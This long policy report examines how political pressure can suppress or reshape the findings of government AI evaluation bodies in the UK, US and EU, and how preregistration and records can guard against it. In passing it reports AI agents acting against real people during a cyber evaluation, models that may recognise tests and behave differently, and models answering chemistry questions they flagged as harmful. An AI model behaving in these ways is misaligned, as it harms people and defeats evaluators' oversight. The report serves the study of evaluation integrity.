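# Keeping government AI evaluation bodies independent of political pressure

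## What government AI evaluators do and what political independence means

A government AI evaluation body tests AI models for capabilities, risks or safeguards and reports what it finds. Governments began setting up such bodies in 2023, mainly to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They test, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network unaided, or how hard it is to bypass its refusals through prompting.

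Ministers use the findings of government AI evaluators. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a figure that came from the government's own testers. Such findings can also embarrass a government that has promised growth from AI, or a company that it favours. Political independence means, roughly, that the prospect of embarrassment does not change the findings.

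### One test from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 the UK's evaluators published the result of a hacking test named Zero Energy, which makes a good example to follow.

Evaluators first need access to the model. The leading commercial models run on their developers' computers, and nobody can use one before release without the company's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute has said its access before release comes with close collaboration with the companies. For Zero Energy, it had three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled. These safeguards are the refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with an attack. Testing without them shows what the model can do, not only what the company lets the public do with it.

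Evaluators then have to build the test. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. The institute developed its recent ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. An earlier range simulated a small, weakly defended company network, and in April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. The evaluators choose how hard to make the test, and this choice matters because a range that every model solves, or that none does, gives no information about the differences between them.

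Running evaluations also carries risks. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and could resume most of its work.

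The evaluators run each model several times because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The institute itself noted the main limit on the result, which is that the safeguards were off, so the runs do not measure what a member of the public could get the models to do.

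Finally, the institute reports its findings to the company and, in part, to the public. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's red team, the staff who attack a system to find its weak points, shares what it finds with the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. When the institute was new, the trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute would publish only select portions of its results and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. The institute usually reports what a model did, under what conditions and how many times, and others decide what to do about it. It did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

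### The three main bodies

The US centre is a small unit of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It can advise companies but not compel them, and they share their models voluntarily. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed,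 according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It was still working on guidance later that month, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on the centre's draft about test methods.

The UK institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the department for science and technology, and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he broke up the department, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, places it under a new unit at Number 10, the prime minister's office. In October, it had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a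 Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). It too only advises. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

Unlike the US centre and the UK institute, which test models but have no supervisory role, the EU AI Office is a supervisor that can also test them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up in early 2024 inside its own digital policy department. The Commission uses the Office to supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It can demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, restrict the model's sale and fine the provider. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

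Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides the UK. Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in 2024, and France founded INESIA, which groups existing state bodies, in 2025.

### Pressure and what it does to a finding

In this report, political pressure means politicians or their appointees using office, money, appointments or threats to change what an evaluator finds or says. The definition is deliberately narrow. A minister who reads an alarming result, publicly disagrees with it and takes no action may have governed badly, but has not put pressure on the evaluator. Nor has an official who spots an arithmetical mistake in a draft and asks for a correction.

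Political pressure can suppress a finding or reshape it. Suppression prevents anyone from making, finishing or publishing the finding. An official would have suppressed the Zero Energy finding, for example, by cancelling the range halfway through its construction or withholding the finished paper. Reshaping changes a finding's method, wording, emphasis or timing so that it gives a different impression. An official could have reshaped the Zero Energy announcement without making any sentence false, by opening with the statement that the tests did not measure the models' performance in public use and moving the clean sweep to the ninth paragraph. Reshaping is harder to catch because outsiders can see a document but have nothing to compare it with. ABC News reports that critics of the US centre's new closeness to the White House worry that its findings "could be altered or muted in deference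 to the tech industry".

Politicians often want reassurance, but a government in a race with a rival country may welcome alarm about the rival's models. MeriTalk notes that the US centre published a comparison of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI, with leading American models, including the possible effects on national security. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone pressured the centre. But a report of that kind is convenient for the US government, so its publication is weak evidence about what would happen to an inconvenient one.

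Capture is a lasting state in which a public body serves the interests of those it exists to examine. Evaluators who depend on a company for access to its next model, and perhaps for their next job, can drift towards gentler tests even if nobody orders or threatens them, so a search for improper instructions would find nothing.

### Independent of whom, and on paper or in fact

Capture concerns influence by companies rather than by government. An evaluation body can be independent of one and not the other.

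The UK's AI Security Institute has close ties to both the government and AI companies. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) then announced two new posts for Leung, one at the institute and one advising the government's AI Taskforce, so the overlap continued in a looser form. The institute says its work on safeguards is meant both to inform governments and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which it describes as a deepening partnership. The US centre works with companies too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale, an AI company, published a benchmark for chemistry risks through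 a partnership with the centre.

None of this amounts to capture. Testers who never spoke to developers would get fewer models and worse information about them, and companies couldn't fix weaknesses they never heard about. The problem arises when one person has obligations to both sides. Matt Clifford, chair of the UK research funder ARIA, planned to keep that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA funds research and does not evaluate models, but the same arrangement at an evaluation body would be worse, because the body would be testing the company's models.

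The two dependencies can also combine. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House reportedly asked the leading companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute lost access for 17 days. A body that relies on a company's goodwill is exposed to pressure from any government the company does not want to antagonize, including a foreign one.

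The other distinction is between formal independence and independence in practice. Formal independence consists of the protections written into law, such as fixed terms of office and duties to publish. Independence in practice is whether the body reaches and publishes findings that its political superiors dislike. The power to compel companies is separate from both, though easily confused with them. The EU AI Office can force a company to give it access to a model, but it is part of the European Commission and answers to commissioners who have their own industrial policies. Its power over companies does not protect it from pressure by those commissioners.

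The UK's AI Security Institute has very little formal independence because it is part of the Cabinet Office. Its independence in practice is harder to judge. At the end of November 2026, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. A letter to Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated 29 November, was on the government's website a day later. This may be a sign of independence, but the warning also helped the prime minister's case for an international agreement on AI, so its publication doesn't show how the government would treat an unwelcome finding. The August incident report is somewhat better evidence of independence, because it embarrassed the institute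 and, to a degree, the government that runs it.

### Why it matters more here than for cars

ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where a US federal agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. If the agency slanted its results, an insurer or a magazine could buy the same car and repeat the test. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model, or on a version whose safeguards only the developer can switch off. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK institute's founding document, argued that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge. That is a good reason for the state to do the testing, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the work, so they have to judge the body that did it.

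Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a competent evaluation body detects 18 of them and never raises a false alarm. If it reports honestly, 82 models get a reassuring report, and 2 of those (about 2%) are dangerous. If officials rewrite half of the 18 alarming findings to sound reassuring, 91 models get a reassuring report, and 11 of those (about 12%) are dangerous. If officials rewrite all 18, every model gets a reassuring report, and 20% are dangerous, the same share as among all new models. A reassuring report then gives no information about whether a model is dangerous, even though the evaluators are as skilled as before.

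If officials instead suppress the 18 alarming reports, the 82 reassuring ones are as reliable as before, and the danger lies among the models the body has published nothing about. Only people who knew that a model had been tested could take the missing report as a warning. If officials steer the evaluators away from any test likely to go badly, even the reassuring reports lose their value.

A serious objection to shielding any public body from ministers is that unelected experts should not set policy. This objection is stronger against a body that can keep a model off the market than against one that only reports what the model did.

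## Tracing where pressure can enter an evaluation

An evaluation goes through about nine stages. Someone chooses the model and the risk, obtains access, assigns staff, and sets the methods and thresholds. Then someone drafts the report, superiors clear it, officials decide what to classify and when to publish, and ministers use the result. Political pressure can enter at any of these stages, and at most of them an improper decision looks the same from outside as an ordinary one. Often the only way to tell them apart is a dated record of who decided what, and why.

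### Before testing starts

Whoever controls an evaluation body's work programme chooses which models it tests and for which risks. That may be the body's head, a minister or another agency. In the US, an executive order of June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the first outside partners get it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that the order gives no public definition of a covered model.

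Under such a system, an official who wanted to spare a company could raise the threshold slightly without outsiders knowing that anyone had made a decision. But a missing test may only mean that the evaluators had no time. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News. If evaluators kept a dated list of the models and risks they considered, with a reason for each omission and the name of the person who decided, a reader could tell which explanation applied. The list could stay confidential as long as someone outside the chain of command could read it.

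The company controls access to its models, and so does any government that can pressure the company. The UK institute went 17 days without new models in September 2026, reportedly after a White House request. The American testing framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it left unclear, among other things, whether companies may share models with foreign governments at all. Suppression at this stage can be partial. The company may supply the model two days before release, or with its safeguards switched on, so that the evaluators run only a third of their tests and find little. Companies also have ordinary reasons for delay, such as fear of theft or a late change to the model. The useful record is the correspondence showing when the body asked for access, what the company answered, which version it supplied and which tests the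 evaluators had to drop.

Managers can weaken a test by reassigning the person who is best at getting a model to perform, and security officials can do so by denying that person access to classified material. People change jobs for many reasons, so a transfer alone is weak evidence of pressure. But a transfer in the week after an alarming preliminary result needs more explanation than one in the week before.

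### Methods and thresholds

The technical staff usually set the methods, but their superiors can influence them through the budget, the deadline or the threshold for raising an alarm. This stage leaves the most room to reshape an evaluation, because a test score can change while the model stays the same. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists four factors besides the model that affect the score: the elicitation procedure (the prompts, tools and effort that evaluators use to bring out a capability), the scoring rule, the assumptions about who the attacker is, and the sampling of attempts.

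The UK institute (AISI) has measured how much one of these choices matters. Evaluators normally cap the number of tokens (small pieces of text) a model can read and write, which limits how long it can work on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model had a time horizon in hacking tasks of about 40 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and about 4 hours with a cap of 50 million. No model finished one of AISI's simulated networks with fewer than 30 million tokens. An official who insisted on the smaller cap, giving cost as the reason, could make that network look safe from every model tested.

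The official's budget explanation might also be true. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run at the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average, but a good estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each. A low cap can also have a scientific reason. AISI has said openly that its 2.5-million cap artificially lowers success rates, and that without the cap its tasks would be too easy to give measurable time horizons. A low cap becomes suspicious when it departs from the body's usual practice without a stated reason, or when someone lowered it after seeing a result.

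Other choices also matter, though unevenly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK institute, tested six models on five sets of difficult problems. Letting a model submit further answers after its first raised success on all five sets, by 6 to 17 percentage points. On one set, expert-level exam questions, resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it was not. Raising the token cap added about 12 points on those questions and almost nothing on a set of medical ones. So anyone who wants to lower a score has to know which choices affect that particular test, and the technical staff are the people who know this.

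*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how far a result can move when several choices vary together. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull a later estimate towards it. The 2,430 versions of the experiment differed in the model, the instructions, the questions, the treatment of outliers and other choices. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could therefore pick a version that supports almost any conclusion and still describe it accurately. Because this was a study of bias, we can't use it to estimate how far a hacking result could move.

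Weak elicitation does the most damage when evaluators report that they found nothing. In the earlier example of 100 new models, the evaluators detected 18 of the 20 dangerous ones. If hurried or underfunded tests detect only 6, then 94 models get reassuring reports and 14 of those models (about 15%, up from 2%) are dangerous, even though nobody has altered the reports. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. If the procedure fails to elicit the capability from the reference model, then failing to elicit it from the new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Even with this control, evaluators can still miss the capability in a new model that recognises the test and behaves differently.

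### One result and two headlines

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 12% of single attempts, and the evaluation body raises an alarm at a success rate of 20%. If the outcome of one attempt does not affect the others, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.88^10, or about 28%, so the model has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

A report could truthfully open with "The model failed in 88% of attempts, and its success rate of 12% was below the alarm threshold of 20%" or with "Given ten attempts, the model completes the task 72% of the time, more than three times the alarm threshold." Just two attempts are enough to exceed the threshold, because they give the model a 23% chance of at least one success.

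The trick works because the threshold does not specify a number of attempts. If the people who set it meant 20% of single attempts, the equivalent for ten attempts is 89% (1 − 0.8^10), and the model is below the threshold on both measures. If they meant a 20% chance of success within ten attempts, the equivalent for a single attempt is about 2%, and the model is above the threshold on both. The headlines conflict only when a drafter compares one measure with a threshold meant for the other.

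The right measure depends on the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on whether their elicitation matches the effort potential attackers would make. A hacker who can fail unnoticed will try again, and ten runs cost about $100 at AISI's average, so the ten-attempt figure fits. The single-attempt figure is closer for an attack that would bring the police after one failure. An honest evaluator could choose either figure, so the evidence to look for is a written reason for the choice, dated before the results came in.

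The 72% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may not be. If something fixed at the start, such as the wording of the prompt, decides whether the model succeeds, ten attempts with that prompt do no better than one, and the ten-attempt figure stays at 12%. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total token budget. Average success rose from 50% to 78% on the medical questions but only from 63% to 65% on research-level mathematics. Each short attempt had a tenth of the tokens, so this is not a clean test of independence, but it is a good reason to measure the ten-attempt success rate by running sets of ten attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

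The 12% figure is uncertain. If it comes from 3 successes in 25 attempts, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 30%, so nobody can say with confidence that the true rate is below 20%. With 12 successes in 100 attempts, the interval is about 7% to 20%. Leaving out the interval can also change the impression a finding gives without stating anything false. In 2026, NIST published statistical guidance with methods that often measure this uncertainty more precisely, and illustrated them with results from 22 frontier models.

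### Fixing the measure in advance

The main defence is preregistration. Before running a test, evaluators write down what they will measure and how they will interpret it, and lodge the dated plan somewhere they cannot alter it. In Vaccaro's template, evaluators record the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on tokens and retries, the main outcome, the rule for interpreting it, and the history of any pilot tests.

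Suppose the plan in the example had set the measure as the share of ten-attempt sets with at least one success, with an alarm at 20%. The evaluators get 72% and raise the alarm. An official can still ask them to add that single attempts succeed 12% of the time, which is useful to know, but cannot replace the planned figure without visibly departing from the plan. If the plan had named single attempts instead, the headline figure would be 12% and there would be no alarm. An official who wanted to frighten the public about a foreign model could not then switch to 72% without the same visible departure. Preregistration doesn't settle which measure is right, but it requires evaluators to choose one before anyone knows whom the choice will help.

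Researchers have shown that preregistration is practical for AI. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), they piloted their method on 14 existing models, registered the full protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released afterwards. A government body could do the same because it tests one generation of models after another. It could fix its plan before the next model exists, when no company or minister knows who will look bad.

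*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) warns that evaluators can easily and quietly relax a criterion written in ordinary prose after an inconvenient result. Its researchers locked the prompts, pass marks and scoring programs in a version-controlled file before collecting data, so that any later edit would show in the file's history. Their software also checked after every request that the company's system had returned the intended version of the model. That check catches accidental substitutions, but a company substituting a model on purpose could presumably return the expected label.

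Official guidance has moved partway in this direction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by a group that includes the UK, the US and the EU, tells evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring. It does not ask them to register the plan publicly, but two reporting schemes, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) and *PREP-Eval v1.0*, do ask for a time-stamped registration. The network's guidance also leaves out safeguard testing and agent testing, which are among these bodies' most politically sensitive work, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too.

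One objection is that evaluators learn as they go, so a rule against using a better prompt found on the third day would make the test worse. The network responds by letting them change the protocol if they record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. In the example, if a new tool raised the single-attempt rate from 12% to 25%, the report would give both figures and the reason for the change. A published hacking test is also easy to train for, so the body could lodge the plan confidentially with an outside custodian and publish only the measure and the threshold.

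Preregistration also moves the pressure to an earlier stage. An official who expects bad news can argue for the single-attempt measure while the plan is still a draft, and will argue with more confidence after seeing pilot results, so the pilot history belongs in the record. Vaccaro cites studies in other fields which found that preregistered research reports smaller effects and more null results. These studies are only indirect evidence about political pressure, because the researchers mostly had reasons to want striking findings, while a government often wants an unremarkable one.

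### From the draft to the minister

The drafter decides what goes in the first paragraph. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, but the two answers it gives would be very useful to an attacker. "The model refused 98% of harmful requests" and "when the model complied, its answers were severely harmful" are both accurate. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, requires evaluators to report the refusal rate and the severity of the answers together, because severity alone doesn't show whether a model complies almost never or almost always. A drafter who gives only one figure may just be short of space, but the omission is easy to spot if the plan names both.

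During clearance, superiors and sometimes other departments review the draft. They can suppress it by never replying, or reshape it by cutting the summary and leaving the annex intact. Reviewers also catch real mistakes and remove company secrets, so edits alone are not evidence of political pressure. An investigator can check whether the edits corrected errors or only softened conclusions if every version is kept on file with each reviewer's name, edits and reasons.

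Officials with the power to classify can withhold a finding, often with good reason. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. Publishing the prompts and tools behind a successful attack would help an attacker, but reporting that the model crossed a threshold usually would not. Honest officials can therefore normally remove the method and publish the finding. Written reasons for each withheld passage would show whether they had done so. A blanket halt on publication provides no such reasons for individual reports. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) describes such a halt to the US centre's public reports in June 2026, amid official concern about misuse of the models.

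Delaying the release of an evaluation's results can be as effective as keeping them secret. In October 2024, a month before the US presidential election, about 40 researchers tested AI systems for two days at an event run by NIST and found 139 new ways to break them. The results were still unpublished when The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* covered the case the following year. A delay can be legitimate, since companies need time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but this reason applies only until the fix is ready. The evaluation body can check whether a delay is justified by agreeing on a publication date with the company at the start and requiring a named person to explain any extension.

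Pressure can enter last through ministers and their press offices, who can quote a finding without its conditions. Narayan's statement to Parliament that the length of hacking tasks had doubled every five months is a mild example, with no sign of bad intent. The figure looks like a rounding of AISI's 4.7 months, which the institute measured with the 2.5-million-token cap. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million, which would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about three months. Nobody expects ministers to list token limits in the Commons, but evaluators can publish a plain summary in their own words at the same time, so that anyone can check the minister's version against it.

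### Pressure that leaves little trace

An evaluator who expects punishment may self-censor without being ordered to, by choosing a shorter test, writing "may" where the data support "does", or sending the draft back for another review. Each choice is defensible, and the evaluator may sincerely believe in it. The two former officials who told the Associated Press about the US centre's informal reporting to the White House asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for current staff. Anonymity is routine in such stories, but their reason suggests that they thought punishment plausible. The unpublished NIST results would look the same from outside whether a superior had blocked them or staff had held them back to avoid trouble. A preregistered plan also helps a little with self-censorship, because a cautious evaluator then has to justify leaving something out.

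Officials can also inflate findings against a foreign rival or a company they dislike, in the same ways. They might allow the rival's model 50 million tokens and the domestic one 2.5 million, or report ten attempts for the rival's model and one for the domestic one. This may meet less resistance, because few people complain that a safety warning is too strong. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models under the same protocol and range of budgets. The international network allows evaluators to use different prompts to get the best out of each model, but says that the scoring should always be the same. Anyone checking a comparison such as the US centre's report on DeepSeek can therefore start with the scoring rules and the token budgets.

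Political pressure is hardest to detect when it keeps a test from starting, because there is no draft to leak and no result to compare with a plan. A manager can simply call the test a low priority every quarter. The remedy is a published rule that triggers testing. For instance, the rule could require the body to test every new model above a stated level of capability for a stated list of risks, and to explain in writing when it does not. Outsiders could then check whether the body had tested each qualifying model on the market or explained why not. Such a rule reduces flexibility, since a small team will sometimes spend a week on a model of little interest while a more worrying one waits.

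## Diagnosing a case: the US centre in 2026

In 2026 the US centre went through two directors, reportedly received an order to stop publishing its reports on leading models, and moved closer to the White House. Few of the records that would show who made these decisions, and why, are public, so anyone judging the case has to rely on press reports, official statements and the centre's website. This evidence varies a lot in strength. The Commerce Department confirmed one director's resignation on the record, but the report of an order to stop publishing rests on unnamed sources. The administration's explanations, where it gave any, were usually anonymous.

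### April: a director dropped within days

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Burns was removed after four days in the job because of ties to Anthropic.

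The department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported from unnamed sources that Burns was still onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. An unnamed Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. In its public statement, the department praised Fall's "scientific leadership" and gave no reason for dropping Burns.

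So it is unclear whether the department removed a serving director or withdrew a job from someone who had not yet started. ABC News wrote "hired and then fired", while the Daily Signal, which published Mitchell's story, corrected an early version that said Burns would leave the centre. The difference matters for designing safeguards because a rule against dismissal does not protect someone who has not yet taken office.

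The reported motive is plausible because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". But not all of the government was hostile to Anthropic. Mitchell notes reports that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos Preview model at the time.

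There is also a legitimate reason to hesitate over such an appointment, because the centre tests Anthropic's models and Burns had only recently left the company. But a conflict-of-interest concern would normally come up before the appointment, and the usual remedy is to keep the person away from decisions about the former employer. Such a concern is also easy to admit in public, yet the department did not give it as the reason.

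### May and June: a vanishing announcement and a halt to reports

On 1 May the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Four days later the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security testing before releasing them. Rozen (2026) checked the link and reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the announcement was no longer on the department's website by 11 May. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately responded to questions. A month later, *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (Axios, 2026) cited one anonymous source who said the centre had been told to take the page down while the White House worked out its order on AI.

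President Trump signed that order on 2 June. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build the classified test of models' cyber capabilities. It did not mention the centre. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, it did give the White House chief of staff, then Susie Wiles, a specific role in designating the models it covers.

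A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal published a story by Amrith Ramkumar headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". As Gil summarised it, unnamed sources told the paper that officials had directed the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The centre would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Asked about this, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said on the record that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirms nor denies the directive.

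Some later references to the halt add no evidence for it because they rely on the Journal's story. These include Gil's article and a letter of 26 June in which the Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible". An Associated Press (AP) investigation, carried by ABC News in November, does add evidence. It found that the reports had stopped and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. There is therefore good evidence that the centre stopped publishing reports of this kind, but weaker evidence about who told it to and why.

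Budd addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He only copied in Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department contains the centre. He evidently thought the decision lay with the White House.

### July: the second departure

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Mitchell (2026) reported the news in *SCOOP*, citing unnamed sources, and the Commerce Department confirmed it on the record the same day. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head of the centre while continuing to run the institute.

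According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed Commerce official said that Fall's appointment "was always intended to be temporary" and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. In April, however, its statement had called Fall the "next Director", and the quoted words did not suggest that the appointment was temporary. The official may have been describing a private understanding. Sixteen weeks after the resignation, the centre still had no permanent head.

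None of these accounts includes Fall's reason for leaving. The resignation came six weeks after the Journal's story, but the public record is equally consistent with a protest against the publication halt, a long-standing plan to leave in summer, or tiredness with the job. Whatever the reason, the resignation matters because it left the centre under an acting head who also has a much larger organisation to run and whom his superiors can replace without removing anyone from a permanent post.

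### August to December: a hidden framework and a new chain of command

The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it on 10 September, when CBS News reported on the delay. The delay is easier to verify than the reported directive of June, because anyone can check whether a government has published a document, but the reason for it is harder to establish. Later in September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. A company could therefore have joined a scheme whose rules the public had never seen, with no published way to tell whether it had kept them.

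In October the lines of authority shifted again. On the 4th, Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported the public announcement that Clayton would lead a new Super Intelligence Force, named after the president's preferred term for AI, "superintelligence". On the 12th, the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

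The Information's two anonymous sources gave different accounts. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around April. Each account favours the speaker's own side, since the White House official blamed Commerce for the trouble and the Commerce official presented Commerce as willing to cooperate. If the Commerce official was right, the White House was already helping to run the centre when its reports stopped, and Cairncross gave the June directive as an invited co-manager.

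On 8 November the AP reported that someone had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were the two former officials who feared repercussions for current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead issued a statement describing the new Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. The reported request may well be part of the same events as the October plan, so it would be a mistake to count the two stories as separate moves. An informal reporting line also leaves no order to read and no definite start date.

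Authority at the White House remained unsettled. After Wiles left as chief of staff, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described Wiles as the official who had directed the departments working on AI until then.

### What the centre and its partners still published

The halt covered the centre's reports on particular systems, and other work continued to appear.

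In July NIST, the centre's parent institute, launched an evaluation platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a source of exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. The centre also published guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI, and NIST is taking comments on the centre's draft about test methods until 22 February 2027. These documents explain how to test models, so they carry less political risk than a report on how badly a named company's model performed.

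DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale published on 28 October, comes closer to a finding. Its 600 questions have answers that could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of human experts, and models usually gave an answer even when they identified it as potentially harmful.

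That result is unfavourable to the AI industry, and it appeared during the halt under a partnership with the centre, which suggests that officials had not blocked everything unwelcome. But Scale published it, and FedScoop quoted only Scale's staff about it. Scale's policy chief said it was up to the government to analyse the results and make policy. DualChem is therefore good evidence that a partner could publish, but only weak evidence that the centre could.

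The centre's website also has an item about GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August. So the centre was still writing publicly about at least one Chinese model two months or more after the reported directive.

### Three explanations

The events could reflect political control of the centre's findings, caution about results that might help an attacker, or poor coordination between Commerce and the White House. All three explanations can be true at once, and different events may have different causes. A fact helps distinguish between the explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the others.

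| Fact | Political control | Security caution | Poor coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce drops Burns within days | Explains it well | Does not explain it | Explains the reversal, not the objection |
| The page on testing agreements disappears | Possible | Weak, since the page announced agreements and not results | Explains it well |
| Reports on models stop in June | Explains it | Explains it | Explains a short pause |
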